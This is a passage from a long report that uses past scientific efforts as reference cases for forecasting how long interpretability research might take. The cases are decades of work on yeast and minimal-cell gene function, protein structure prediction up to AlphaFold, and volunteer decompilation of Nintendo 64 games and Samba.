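In 1996, more than half the genes of baker's yeast had no known role. Wood and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden in plain sight* that biologists had characterised 82% of the yeast's genes, but that this share had risen only slightly in the previous ten years.

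In 2007 two biologists, Pena-Castillo and Hughes, asked why more than 1,000 yeast genes were still uncharacterised. They extrapolated from their data and expected an almost complete list by about 2020. In June 2023 the yeast database still listed 932 proteins of unknown function, about 14% of the total. Unlike Kahneman's committee, which was planning its own project, Pena-Castillo and Hughes used the field's record, but their forecast still failed because of the slowdown.

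Tantoso and colleagues measured the rate by counting papers. A paper that mentions several genes counts as a fraction of a paper for each, in proportion to the mentions. The total for gene *i* is

$$f_i=\sum_{j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n_{j}}$$

where *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times paper *j* mentions gene *i*, and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of times it mentions any gene. If a paper mentions one gene 30 times and another 10 times, the first gets 0.75 of a paper and the second 0.25. Tantoso and colleagues then divided the number of genes below each total by the number that pass it in a recent year:

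| Literature on the gene | Yeast genes still below it | Genes passing it per year | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 640 | about 30 | 21 |
| Five papers' worth | 3,801 | about 70 | 54 |
| Ten papers' worth | 4,760 | about 100 | 48 |

From this they concluded that the yeast list will take about another 50 years to complete, which means the 2070s. The figure is rough. According to the table, the last gene would reach ten papers' worth six years before the last gene reaches five, which is impossible. The calculation also assumes constant rates, although the number of genes passing five papers' worth each year has been falling since 2013.

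The bigger weakness is that the number of papers is only a proxy for knowledge. The yeast database lists 932 proteins of unknown function, but five times as many genes have less than ten papers' worth of literature. Five papers were enough to explain PIG-K. The projection is best read as the time until biologists have studied every yeast gene in reasonable depth. They could assign each gene at least one broad role much earlier.

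In *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli* (2023), the same group (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues) projected a full list for *E. coli* in 25 to 30 years, provided that work on neglected genes did not decline further. They gave no completion date for humans in that paper, but noted that first reports on human genes had peaked at about 550 in 2000. By 2017 the number had fallen to a third of that, according to *A decline in gene discoveries*, an article from A*STAR, the Singapore agency where the group works.

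Carme and colleagues at PomBase are much more optimistic about fission yeast, and hope to have a comprehensive causal model of the cell within three years. They had placed 1,296 proteins in about 15 months, and at that pace the roughly 3,100 others with a known role would take about three years. But the curators started with metabolism because biologists already understood it well, much as Kahneman's team began with the easier chapters. The 616 genes without a known role will also need new experiments before anyone can put them in a model.

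### A cell with almost no spare genes

The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 should be easier to explain than any other, because researchers removed nearly every gene it could live without. Its predecessor was a *Mycoplasma* cell that the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2010, which ran on a synthetic genome of 901 genes. Researchers first designed a smaller genome from what biologists knew about each gene, but *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that this design did not produce a living cell. They then inserted pieces of DNA into the genome to disrupt its genes, and observed which disruptions the cells survived. Hutchison and colleagues used the results to build JCVI-syn3.0 in 2016. It has 473 genes, of which 438 encode proteins, and its population doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for its natural ancestor.

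Almost every gene in this cell is necessary for normal growth. Yet *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that 149 of the cell's 473 genes had no specific known function when the cell was first described, and that 79 of those did not fit even a broad category.

How many of the 149 genes still have no known function depends on whether predictions count. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism*, a 2022 review, reports that computer methods had suggested functions for 66 of them, which would leave 83. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) proposed other functions by reasoning as an engineer would about what a cell needs. In the latest attempt, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) started with 56 proteins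 that had no informative label in 2016 and no proposal from Danchin and Fang. They compared the proteins' sequences, and their shapes as predicted by the neural network AlphaFold, with those of known proteins. They found useful similarities for 16 proteins but not for the other 40.

Experiments have not yet confirmed the 16, and some explain very little even if they are right. The protein made by one essential gene resembles a bacterial toxin but differs from it at all four amino acids the toxin needs to work. Biologists can now name the protein's relatives, but they still don't know why the cell dies without it. Different methods also give different answers. The most successful earlier method found only about half of the same similarities, and Mushegian and colleagues interpret many of those differently.

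The failed design is useful evidence about editing a genome to get a chosen result. Biologists could synthesise any genome they chose, but they did not know enough to design one that worked until they had tested which genes the cell could lose. Even then, the cells grew into long filaments until researchers put back 19 of the removed genes.

### Hard genes and neglected genes

More money would speed up the work if biologists have neglected the remaining genes, but it would help much less if those genes are hard to study.

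Plenty of evidence shows that researchers neglect many genes. In yeast, 235 genes, under 4% of the total, account for about 45% of the literature. In humans, Sinha and colleagues found that 4,817 well-studied proteins account for 94% of the literature, while thousands of others have never appeared in a paper. The number of life-science papers published each year doubled between 2000 and 2017, so a shortage of research cannot explain the fall in first reports.

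Careers and grants explain part of this pattern. A yeast gene takes nearly seven years on average after its first mention to reach one paper's worth of literature, and even genes first mentioned since 2000 take about 14 years to reach ten papers' worth. Tantoso and colleagues estimate that reaching ten takes about 30 actual papers and costs at least $8 million. A young researcher typically has a contract of five years or less and a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars, so choosing an unknown gene is a serious risk. For a well-known gene, the tools already exist and colleagues will cite the results.

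However, neglect and difficulty are partly linked. Thomas Stoeger and colleagues showed in 2018 that a small set of a gene's chemical, physical and biological properties predicts much of the attention it receives. Some of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study, so difficulty may be part of the reason researchers neglect certain genes.

A fall in first reports is also weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because biologists eventually run out of unreported genes. By 2019 they had mentioned about 95% of the genes in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. But a shortage of genes cannot explain why fewer yeast genes per year now pass a total of five papers' worth of research, since 3,801 are still below that level.

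The wait for a gene's first paper's worth of research has stayed at about seven years for decades, although better technology has shortened the later stages. Tantoso and colleagues take this to mean that each new gene requires an ingenious idea. It could also mean that nobody works on the gene for most of those seven years. Pena-Castillo and Hughes considered more specific reasons for the difficulty. Some genes have backups, so removing one changes nothing visible, and others are active only in conditions that laboratories seldom reproduce.

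The minimal cell offers a partial check, since it has few backups and grows in a standard laboratory medium. Its leftover genes are hard to study for another reason. About 61% of Mushegian and colleagues' 56 proteins, compared with 11% of all the proteins in the cell, contain no recognisable domain, meaning a segment shared with other known proteins, so researchers cannot use the usual shortcut of looking up a better-studied relative. Some of the delay would therefore remain even if every gene received equal attention. But neglect better explains the slowdown after 2000, because the genes did not become harder to study then and the tools improved. The 50-year projection for yeast assumes that research incentives stay as they are.

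### Regulation, and models that predict without explaining

A complete list of protein functions would still not explain the human genome. Barely 2% of it codes for proteins, and Quanta Magazine describes how cells switch genes on and off as the harder problem. Cells do this partly through enhancers, stretches of DNA where proteins gather to activate a gene that may be millions of letters away. The genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, and one enhancer can affect several genes. The same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another, depending on which other proteins are present. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at Edinburgh, called it "embarrassing" that researchers still don't know where all the enhancers are, 25 years after the project.

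The goal a forecaster would have to predict changed over time. In 1990 it was to find the genes, and by 2001 biologists were counting how many had a function. Now a full list of functions would be only a first step.

Some researchers hope to avoid the difficulty by using neural networks trained on large amounts of genomic data, such as Evo 2, Genos and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome. Biologists use them to predict how a difference in DNA sequence affects processes in the cell and, ultimately, traits such as the risk of a disease. They don't have to specify which enhancer acts on which gene, because training is supposed to capture such relationships implicitly.

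Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful but limited by missing data on the body's many cell types and how they change during development. Adrian Woolfson, whose company plans to design organisms with AI, argues that such models cannot predict every consequence of a mutation, because some consequences depend on things outside the genome, such as diet and environment, that better training on sequences alone would not capture.

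Researchers have also used neural networks for the narrower task of labelling unknown genes. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023) describes a network that predicts which chemical reaction a protein speeds up. It made predictions for 464 of 1,569 *E. coli* proteins that lacked good experimental evidence, compared with 82 for an earlier program. These counts don't measure how many of the predictions were correct.

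The common objection to a black box is that it leaves out the explanation, so a doctor could learn from an accurate network that a mutation is dangerous, but not why. This objection is decisive for mechanistic explanation but doesn't matter for behavioural prediction. One possible reply is to interpret the network and learn biology from it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is working on this with the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, as Goodfire's founder Eric Ho explains in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. If this works, the explanation of the genome will have come partly from interpretability, and the time it took could no longer serve as an independent guide to how long interpretability takes.

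### The genome's record on the four milestones

Durations for unfinished milestones start at the organism's first nearly complete genome sequence, except for the minimal cell, where they start at its construction in 2016.

| Milestone | Status in 2026 | Entry in a table of durations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete readout | Reached in 2003 for a nearly complete human sequence, and in 2022 without gaps | 13 or 32 years from the start in 1990 |
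| Behavioural prediction | Partial, for the effects of some changes in DNA; not reached for a whole human being | More than 23 years, censored |
| Mechanistic explanation | Partial, for thousands of single genes; not reached for any of the genomes described here | About 30 years for baker's yeast, 23 for humans and 10 for the minimal cell, all censored |
| Editing to order | Partial: researchers can build a whole bacterial genome, but had to find a working minimal design by trial and error | About 10 years for the minimal cell and 23 for humans, both censored |

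## Case history: protein structure prediction, solved after decades by a neural network

Biologists trying to work out what a gene does often start with the shape of its protein, because the shape largely determines what the protein can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, and most chains fold by themselves into a characteristic shape. Researchers tried for half a century to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. Their results on the hardest proteins barely improved between 2002 and 2016. By the end of 2020, a neural network was predicting most shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

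### Why trying every shape is hopeless

John Kendrew and his colleagues unveiled the first three-dimensional model of a protein in 1958. They had grown crystals of myoglobin from sperm whale meat and worked out the positions of its atoms from the way the crystals scattered X-rays. The model was so irregular that it gave no hint of a general rule. Mapping one protein in a laboratory still typically takes weeks to months (McDonough, 2024, *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*). Sequencing is far quicker, so the share of known protein sequences covered by the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, fell from 2% in 2004 to less than 0.1% in 2021, even though the archive kept growing (Pearce and Zhang, 2021, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*).

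In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen gave researchers a reason to think they could predict the shapes instead. He unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, removed the chemicals, and found that the enzyme recovered its shape and its activity without help. The order of the amino acids must therefore determine the shape. Some proteins need helper molecules to fold correctly, but most do not.

A computer cannot simply test every possible shape and keep the most stable one. Suppose that each amino acid in a chain of 100 can sit in only three positions relative to its neighbour. The number of shapes is

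$$3^{100}\approx 5\times10^{47}$$

At ten trillion shapes a second, a random search would take about 10<sup>27</sup> years, and the universe is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old. McDonough gives 10<sup>52</sup> years, which implies more positions per amino acid or a slower search. But many proteins fold within a thousandth of a second, so folding can't be a random search.

Researchers could also try to simulate the physical forces that pull the chain into shape. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science’s next frontiers* (2021) reports that this worked only for the smallest proteins, because the folded shape is only slightly more stable than the alternatives and small errors in the simulated forces lead to the wrong answer. The biophysicist Ken Dill said that when the forces are wrong, a bigger computer only produces wrong answers faster.

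The method that did work was to start from the known structure of a related protein, since related proteins tend to have similar shapes. In 1969, in the first published attempt at structure prediction, researchers adjusted a wire model of an enzyme from egg white to fit the sequence of a similar protein from cow's milk. Proteins with no relative of known structure remained hard to predict.

### A blind contest with an agreed score

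By the early 1990s several groups were reporting success, but some of them already knew the structures they claimed to predict. In response, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started a blind contest in 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured or are about to measure, and publish only the sequences. Contestants typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the organisers choose proteins that will stretch the current methods, so a typical protein is easier to predict than a typical CASP target.

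The main score is the global distance test, or GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as it can and checks how far each amino acid is from its true position:

$$\text{GDT-TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here *P*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *d* ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the length of a chemical bond. If 40% of a model's amino acids are within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and all of them within eight, the model scores 70. A model that gets half the chain exactly right and the other half wrong by more than eight ångströms still scores 50, whereas a simple average of the errors could make it look worthless.

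*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide to the scale. Models that score about 20 are largely random, and those that score about 50 have the right overall fold. At 70 the local detail is mostly right too, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

### From standstill to AlphaFold

In the first contest, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random. They were slightly better in the second, in 1996. Over the next three rounds, researchers learned to find more distantly related proteins to use as templates, which improved predictions for targets of intermediate difficulty. Overall progress then largely stopped from 2002 until 2016. Scores on the easiest targets were already above 80, while those on the hardest stayed around 40.

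During the standstill, researchers were improving another source of information, the sequences of related proteins. A mutation in one amino acid often makes the folded protein less stable, and a second mutation in an amino acid that touches it can repair the damage. If two positions tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape, even if they are far apart on the chain. With enough of these contacts, researchers could work out the fold.

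Positions can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will often change together. Early methods compared two positions at a time and couldn't distinguish these indirect links from contacts. From about 2010, a technique called direct coupling analysis fitted all the pairs at once, so it could attribute the link between A and C to B. In 2017 researchers showed that neural networks could predict contacts well even from a small family of proteins, and could also estimate distances between positions.

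In the 2018 contest, several leading groups used neural networks to predict distances, which helped raise the best scores on the hardest targets from around 40 to over 60. The winner was AlphaFold, a newcomer from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. It predicted how likely each distance was for each pair of amino acids, then adjusted the chain to make its distances as likely as possible. AlphaFold won by more than the usual margin, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

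AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's entry in 2020, had a median score of 92.4. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next best models scored below 60. DeepMind had redesigned the network and trained it as a whole to turn a sequence into a finished structure, instead of training it to predict distances and leaving the rest to a separate step. The network kept the related sequences in one track and the distances between amino acids in another, and repeatedly used each to correct the other. According to Pearce and Zhang, AlphaFold 2 reached experimental quality for about 35% of proteins that had no useful template. The average in the previous three rounds was 0%.

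| Contest | Typical best score on the hardest targets | Main source of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Close to random, or about 20 | None yet |
| 2002 to 2016 | Around 40 | Little overall progress |
| 2018 | Over 60 | Distances predicted by neural networks |
| 2020 | Above 80 for AlphaFold 2, below 60 for others | One network trained from sequence to structure |

The results were so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unnamed group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory could check using a membrane protein from a microbe. It had held X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade but had not managed to work out the structure from them. With AlphaFold 2's models as a starting point, the team solved it readily. This was only one protein, but because its structure had been unknown, the test ruled out the most obvious way of cheating,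 which was to use a leaked answer.

### What made the jump possible

The goal of protein structure prediction had not changed since the 1960s, unlike that of genome research, which moved from finding genes to explaining them. CASP also scored every group by the same measure, whereas Gao concedes that full understanding of a neural network has no rigorous definition. Outsiders could enter the contest without first settling what counted as success, and developers could train software directly on its distance from the right answer.

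The experimental archive mattered at least as much. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over 50 years. From 2000 to 2015, the Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins to fill gaps in the archive. By its end, the biophysicist Vincenzo Carnevale told Physics Today, researchers were no longer finding new kinds of structure. The scores stood still over almost the same period, so the field was accumulating the data a learning method would need while its published results suggested it was stuck.

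The method came largely from elsewhere. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, a technique from language processing that lets a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others. Within months, an academic group at the University of Washington built a comparable network, RoseTTAFold, working mainly from a 30-minute talk by DeepMind. RoseTTAFold would have scored an average of about 80 on the hardest targets of 2020. This suggests that the data and general ideas were enough for a strong result, and that DeepMind's engineering accounted for the last ten points or so.

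RNA is a rough comparison, because CASP added it in 2022 and contestants tried the same kinds of network on it. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 these networks were no better at RNA than older methods, and that both did very badly without a template. RNA may be a harder problem, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of measured structures is the more likely reason. The archive released only 116 structures of RNA alone that year. If they are right, a contest and a powerful learning method were not enough without the decades of laboratory work that proteins had received.

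DeepMind also chose its problems for these features. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* quotes research chief Pushmeet Kohli on a strategy of grand challenges with "a concrete goal". DeepMind picked protein structure partly because it looked suitable, so a forecaster should be wary of treating AlphaFold as a typical case of AI applied to a hard scientific problem.

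### Results since 2020

Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since, mainly because there is little room left for improvement. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, and think most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as errors in the measurements allow. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that contestants in 2024 got the overall fold of every target right. Large proteins are still harder to predict. Of the 21 targets whose best score fell below 90, only three came from proteins shorter than 500 amino acids.

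Most proteins work in combination with others, and predicting how they fit together is harder than predicting the structure of a single protein. Accuracy at the points of contact rose greatly in 2022, when contestants applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes, but little in 2024. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls complexes an "unsolved challenge" and reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, because the two molecules have not evolved together and so lack the paired mutations that reveal contacts.

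The organisers designed the 2026 contest around these weaknesses. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and lists antibody complexes, RNA and molecules that change shape among the areas to test. The conference opened on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best result. The report came from the team's own side and gave rankings but no scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

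### Whether the folding problem is solved

McDonough divides the folding problem into three questions: what forces fold the chain, how it folds so quickly, and whether anyone can predict the final shape from the sequence. She says AlphaFold 2 answered only the last, and the other two remain unsolved. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had worked on neural networks for the same task, told her that AlphaFold had solved "a sliver of a much bigger problem". He also wondered whether prediction without understanding still counts as science.

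Lupas and colleagues reply that the basic problem was to deduce a protein's shape from its sequence, and that AlphaFold 2 can do this for most proteins. They think that demanding understanding as well is a matter of "semantics". But they say the program needs access to databases of sequences and structures, and the protein has to be one that folds. They also say that a full solution would cover how a protein folds and how it changes shape when it interacts with other molecules.

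Dill disagrees with both sides about how much was already understood. He told Physics Today that statistical physics had largely explained folding before AlphaFold. On this view, the possible shapes form a kind of funnel in which many routes lead downhill in energy to the folded state, so the chain doesn't have to search through every shape. This explains in general terms how proteins fold so quickly, but not which route a particular protein takes or why some proteins misfold and contribute to diseases such as Parkinson's.

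Lupas and colleagues are right that the dispute is mostly about words if the aim is to name an achievement. But it matters a great deal for a table of durations, because AlphaFold 2, like the genomic models, predicts without explaining the mechanism.

The success has clear limits even as prediction. Anfinsen assumed that each sequence has one working shape, but many proteins switch between several. Others have no stable shape, at least until they bind to something, and Pearce and Zhang cite an estimate that these proteins make up about 30% of human proteins. In the 2024 contest, ten targets had more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one prediction reached high accuracy for a shape nobody had seen. AlphaFold 2 was also not designed to predict the effects of mutations, which doctors often want to know.

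### Studying the predictor

AlphaFold 2 is a trained network, so its users have replaced one system they could not explain with another. AlQuraishi, his colleague Nazim Bouatta and their students built an open version, OpenFold, which outsiders can retrain. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reported in January 2026 that the project publishes its training data and source code as well as its models.

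Bouatta and AlQuraishi used OpenFold to study how such a network learns, by examining the structures it predicted at successive stages of training. These were at first one-dimensional, then two-dimensional, and only later three-dimensional. Real proteins do not fold in that order. The finding describes how the network's predictions improved during training, but it does not identify the internal calculations that turn a sequence into a shape. AlQuraishi hopes researchers will find out whether these networks have learned physics that people have missed, but he calls this "a tall order".

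A related doubt applies to general-purpose AI models. AI companies and independent researchers reported a series of promising results on proteins with these models in late 2026. But Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately when they could not. The agents' success therefore seems to depend heavily on looking up related proteins, much as the 1969 modellers did.

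### What a forecaster would have said in 2014

Suppose a forecaster in 2014 wanted to know when scores on the hardest targets would reach 90. Scores had stayed around 40 since 2002, and if that trend continued, they would never reach 90. Since 1994, however, they had risen from about 20 to about 40, or one point a year, and at that rate the remaining 50 points would take until 2064. AlphaFold 2 came close to 90 in 2020, six years after the forecast.

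In a comment Google DeepMind (2020) published with the results, the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

Someone who followed the methods instead of the headline scores would have had some warning. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*, write that deep learning entered contact prediction at the 2012 contest, and that predicting contacts and distances had been the main route to progress since 2014. According to Pearce and Zhang, the share of predicted contacts that were correct rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018. With so few correct in 2014, a careful forecaster could have known about the technique then without expecting it to succeed. AlQuraishi recalls that in 2018 colleagues still thought accurate prediction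 would need physics.

By the end of 2018, simple extrapolation would have worked. Scores had risen by 20 points in the previous two years, and at that pace they would have reached 90 in 2021. The same method would have failed for protein complexes after their large gain in 2022, since the next contest brought little improvement. Neither flat scores nor rapidly rising ones reliably predicted later progress, so a forecast made in 2014 should have covered a much wider range of dates than extrapolating the scores would have given.

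### Protein structure on the four milestones

For proteins, the readout milestone means obtaining the amino acid sequence, which biologists can get from the gene. The editing-to-order milestone means designing a protein that does a chosen job, and designers have had real but uneven success. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models designed proteins to attach to five chosen targets, with specialised programs helping to supply the sequences. About 11% of the designs attached in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. That rate is useful to a laboratory that can test many candidates, but it is far from building a protein to a specification with no surprises.

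The durations below start with the first published prediction in 1969, unless the table gives another date.

| Milestone | Status in 2026 | Entry in a table of durations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete readout | Reached for about 200 million proteins by 2021 | Short for any one protein, once biologists have sequenced its gene |
| Behavioural prediction | Reached in 2020 for the usual shape of most single folded proteins; partial for complexes; not reached for moving and disordered proteins | 51 years, or 26 from the first CASP in 1994; the unfinished parts are censored at 57 years |
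| Mechanistic explanation | Largely reached for folding in general, if Dill is right; not reached for the routes of most individual proteins | 57 years, censored, on the stricter reading |
| Editing to order | Partial: some designed proteins attach to their targets, but most of those in OpenAI's test did not | 57 years, censored |

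## Case history: reverse-engineering compiled software

Interpretability researchers themselves chose compiled software as a comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020. Researchers at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition a year later, comparing their work to how a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Later definitions kept the comparison, including Nanda's in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

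A binary is a program stored as the long list of numbered instructions that a processor runs. Since 2019, hobbyists have turned the complete binaries of several video games from the 1990s and 2000s back into source code. The best-documented projects took between about 20 months and four years, which makes software by far the fastest of the case histories. The recovered code does exactly what the original did, but the hobbyists are still working out what much of it is for.

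### What compiling throws away

Programmers usually write in a language such as C, with names for the quantities they use and comments for other programmers. A compiler translates this text into instructions for one kind of processor. It drops the names and comments, which the processor doesn't need, and most of the information about types, such as whether a number is a count of coins or a position in memory. If asked to optimise, it also reorders, merges and deletes steps. The arithmetic, the fixed numbers and the conditions that decide what happens next survive in some form, because the program's behaviour depends on them.

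Consider a hypothetical game function that adds newly found coins to the player's total and stops at 999:

```c
/* The counter only has room for three digits. */
int add_coins(int coins, int found) {
    int total = coins + found;
    if (total > 999) {
        total = 999;
    }
    return total;
}
```

A compiler for the Nintendo 64, a games console from 1996, could turn this into five instructions, plus two idle ones that the processor needs after a jump:

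| Machine code | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 00851021 | addu v0, a0, a1 | Add the two inputs |
| 284303E8 | slti v1, v0, 1000 | Check whether the sum is below 1000 |
| 14600002 | bnez v1, end | If it is, skip the next step |
| 240203E7 | li v0, 999 | Replace the sum with 999 |
| 03E00008 | jr ra | Return the result |

The game cartridge holds only the first column. Software can produce the second by looking each number up in the processor's manual. Getting back to C takes some guesswork, and a reasonable attempt would be:

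```c
int func_80012A40(int arg0, int arg1) {
    int temp = arg0 + arg1;
    if (temp >= 1000) {
        temp = 999;
    }
    return temp;
}
```

This code correctly describes what the function computes, and it should compile to the same instructions. But it doesn't mention coins, and the reason for the limit is permanently lost. To find out what the function is for, someone has to check which other parts of the game use it, or watch what it does when the player picks up a coin. Nobody can tell from the binary whether the programmer wrote "more than 999" or "at least 1000", because both produce the same file.

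### Matching one function at a time

In Software Engineering Daily's *N64 Hackers* (2024), Ethan Roseman and Mark Street, who work on such reconstructions, explain how a project proceeds. The volunteers first separate the code on the cartridge from the images, music and other data. They translate the code into written instructions like those in the middle column above, and write a script that reassembles everything into a file identical to the original. At that stage, none of the code is in C. They then replace the functions with C one by one, recompile, and compare the result with the original byte by byte. They call this matching decompilation, and the percentage a project publishes is the share of the code it has replaced this way.

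Street compares the work to a very long book of Sudokus, in which some puzzles take hours but each is known to have a solution. The volunteers have built a tool that shows the original instructions beside the new ones and highlights the differences. Another tool makes random changes to code that almost matches and recompiles it repeatedly to find a version with fewer differences. Anyone who is stuck can post a function on a shared website, decomp.me, for others to try.

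The test is very strict because two identical files behave identically on every input, including ones nobody has tried. Interpretability has no comparable test, since even the formula for the modular-addition network left part of the network's output scores unexplained.

Yet reconstructed code can pass the strictest available test, an exact match, even when the team is wrong about how the developers built the program. While reconstructing the game *Paper Mario*, Roseman's team could match many functions only by adding contorted code that no programmer would have written. The team suspected it had the wrong compiler, but it had the right one and had left off a single setting. Once someone found the setting, the volunteers could delete the contorted code and everything still matched.

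The method also depends on having the original compiler, often the exact minor version. The *Paper Mario* team found its compiler because the game's developer had listed the version on a public website. But some reconstructions of games for the GameCube, Nintendo's next console, are stuck because nobody has the right version. One compiler for the first PlayStation came on a floppy disk that the volunteers have never found, so they built an approximation from the public source code of a related version.

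### How long the projects took

The first well-known reconstruction, of *Super Mario 64*, took two years and ended in 2019, according to VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled*. The game was relatively easy to reconstruct. Street recalls that Nintendo had compiled at least one version without optimisation, so each line of C became a few instructions in the expected order. The cartridge also held only 8 megabytes, most of which was not code.

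*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* came on a 32-megabyte cartridge. Dozens of volunteers, who called themselves the Zelda Reverse Engineering Team, finished matching its functions in November 2021. They told VGC they had once thought they might never match every function. The work took nearly two years according to VGC, and about 21 months according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022).

The same team began on the sequel, *Majora's Mask*, in March 2021 and finished the American version in December 2024, as Nintendo Life (2024) reported. The sequel's cartridge is the same size, its developers had built it on the same engine, and the volunteers now had better tools and more experience. The work still took 45 months, so a forecaster who used *Ocarina of Time* as the obvious precedent would have predicted less than half the actual time. The game itself may not have been harder, because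 the two projects overlapped for eight months and volunteers can leave or prefer other work.

| Game | Who did the work | Time to a full match |
|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario 64* | A mostly private group of volunteers | About 24 months, to 2019 |
| *Ocarina of Time* | Dozens of volunteers | About 21 months, to November 2021 |
| *Majora's Mask* | The *Ocarina of Time* team | 45 months, to December 2024 |
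| *Snowboard Kids 2* | One main developer, other volunteers and AI agents | About 20 months, to May 2026 |

The projects in the table all succeeded, and news sites mostly report a reconstruction when it reaches 100%. Nobody publishes a list of abandoned projects, so the table can't be used to estimate the share that never finish. When the *Majora's Mask* reconstruction was done, Android Authority described the team's projects on three later Zelda games as years from completion. A contributor to the reconstruction of *Dinosaur Planet*, a game that was never released, told Read Only Memo in *Dinosaur Planet Recompiled is the perfect game* that the work was still at an early stage in 2025. Street expects that anyone who tried a PlayStation 5 game would be "pretty stuck" without the original compiler, and such a game can have hundreds of developers.

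Samba took much longer because its target kept changing. It is free software that lets other computers share files and printers with Windows machines, using a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that Microsoft had left largely undocumented. Andrew Tridgell, then a doctoral student in Canberra, released a first version in January 1992. He and later contributors worked mainly by watching the messages Microsoft's programs exchanged, sending variations and studying the replies. How long the project took depends on which feature counts as success. Samba was a useful file server within a few weeks. But Microsoft kept extending the protocol, and it took 21 years, until December 2012, for Samba to fully take over the job of a modern Windows domain controller, the server that checks users' passwords and permissions. By then the volunteers had also had Microsoft's official documentation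 for about five years, under a 2007 agreement.

AI developers also replace their models every few months, whereas the games in the table stay the same however long the volunteers take. A reconstruction of one particular network would have a fixed target too, but a programme to understand whatever network is currently in use would be closer to Samba, whose target kept changing.

### What professional reverse engineers aim for

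Professional reverse engineers look for the part of a program that bears on their question and rarely try to recover the whole thing. Commercial binaries can be hundreds of megabytes, and professionals consider translating all of one a waste of time. Votipka and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers and watched them retrace their work on a recent program. The participants typically began with an overview, then scanned the parts that looked relevant, and only then ran experiments to answer specific questions.

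Experts also guess a great deal. If a block of code receives images and multiplies many fractional numbers, it is probably decompressing the images, and an analyst who recognises the pattern can move on without reading the details. Experts can also use standard tools, developed over decades, that take hours to analyse a large binary before a person looks at it. In interpretability's terms, the professionals are pragmatists, while the ambitious projects come mostly from people who love a particular game and have chosen one small enough to finish.

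### Reconstruction by AI agents

The reconstruction of *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game, shows how far language models have changed the work. Chris Lewis began it in September 2024. *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, which he wrote in late 2025, describes how he left Anthropic's Claude to work through the game unattended, sometimes for more than eight hours at a time. A script picked the function that looked easiest, gave it to Claude with the usual matching tools, and told it to give up if ten attempts brought no progress. Lewis first rated difficulty with his own formula, based mostly on the number of instructions and branches. After a few hundred successes and failures, he replaced it with a fitted statistical model and found that his guesses at the weights had been far off.

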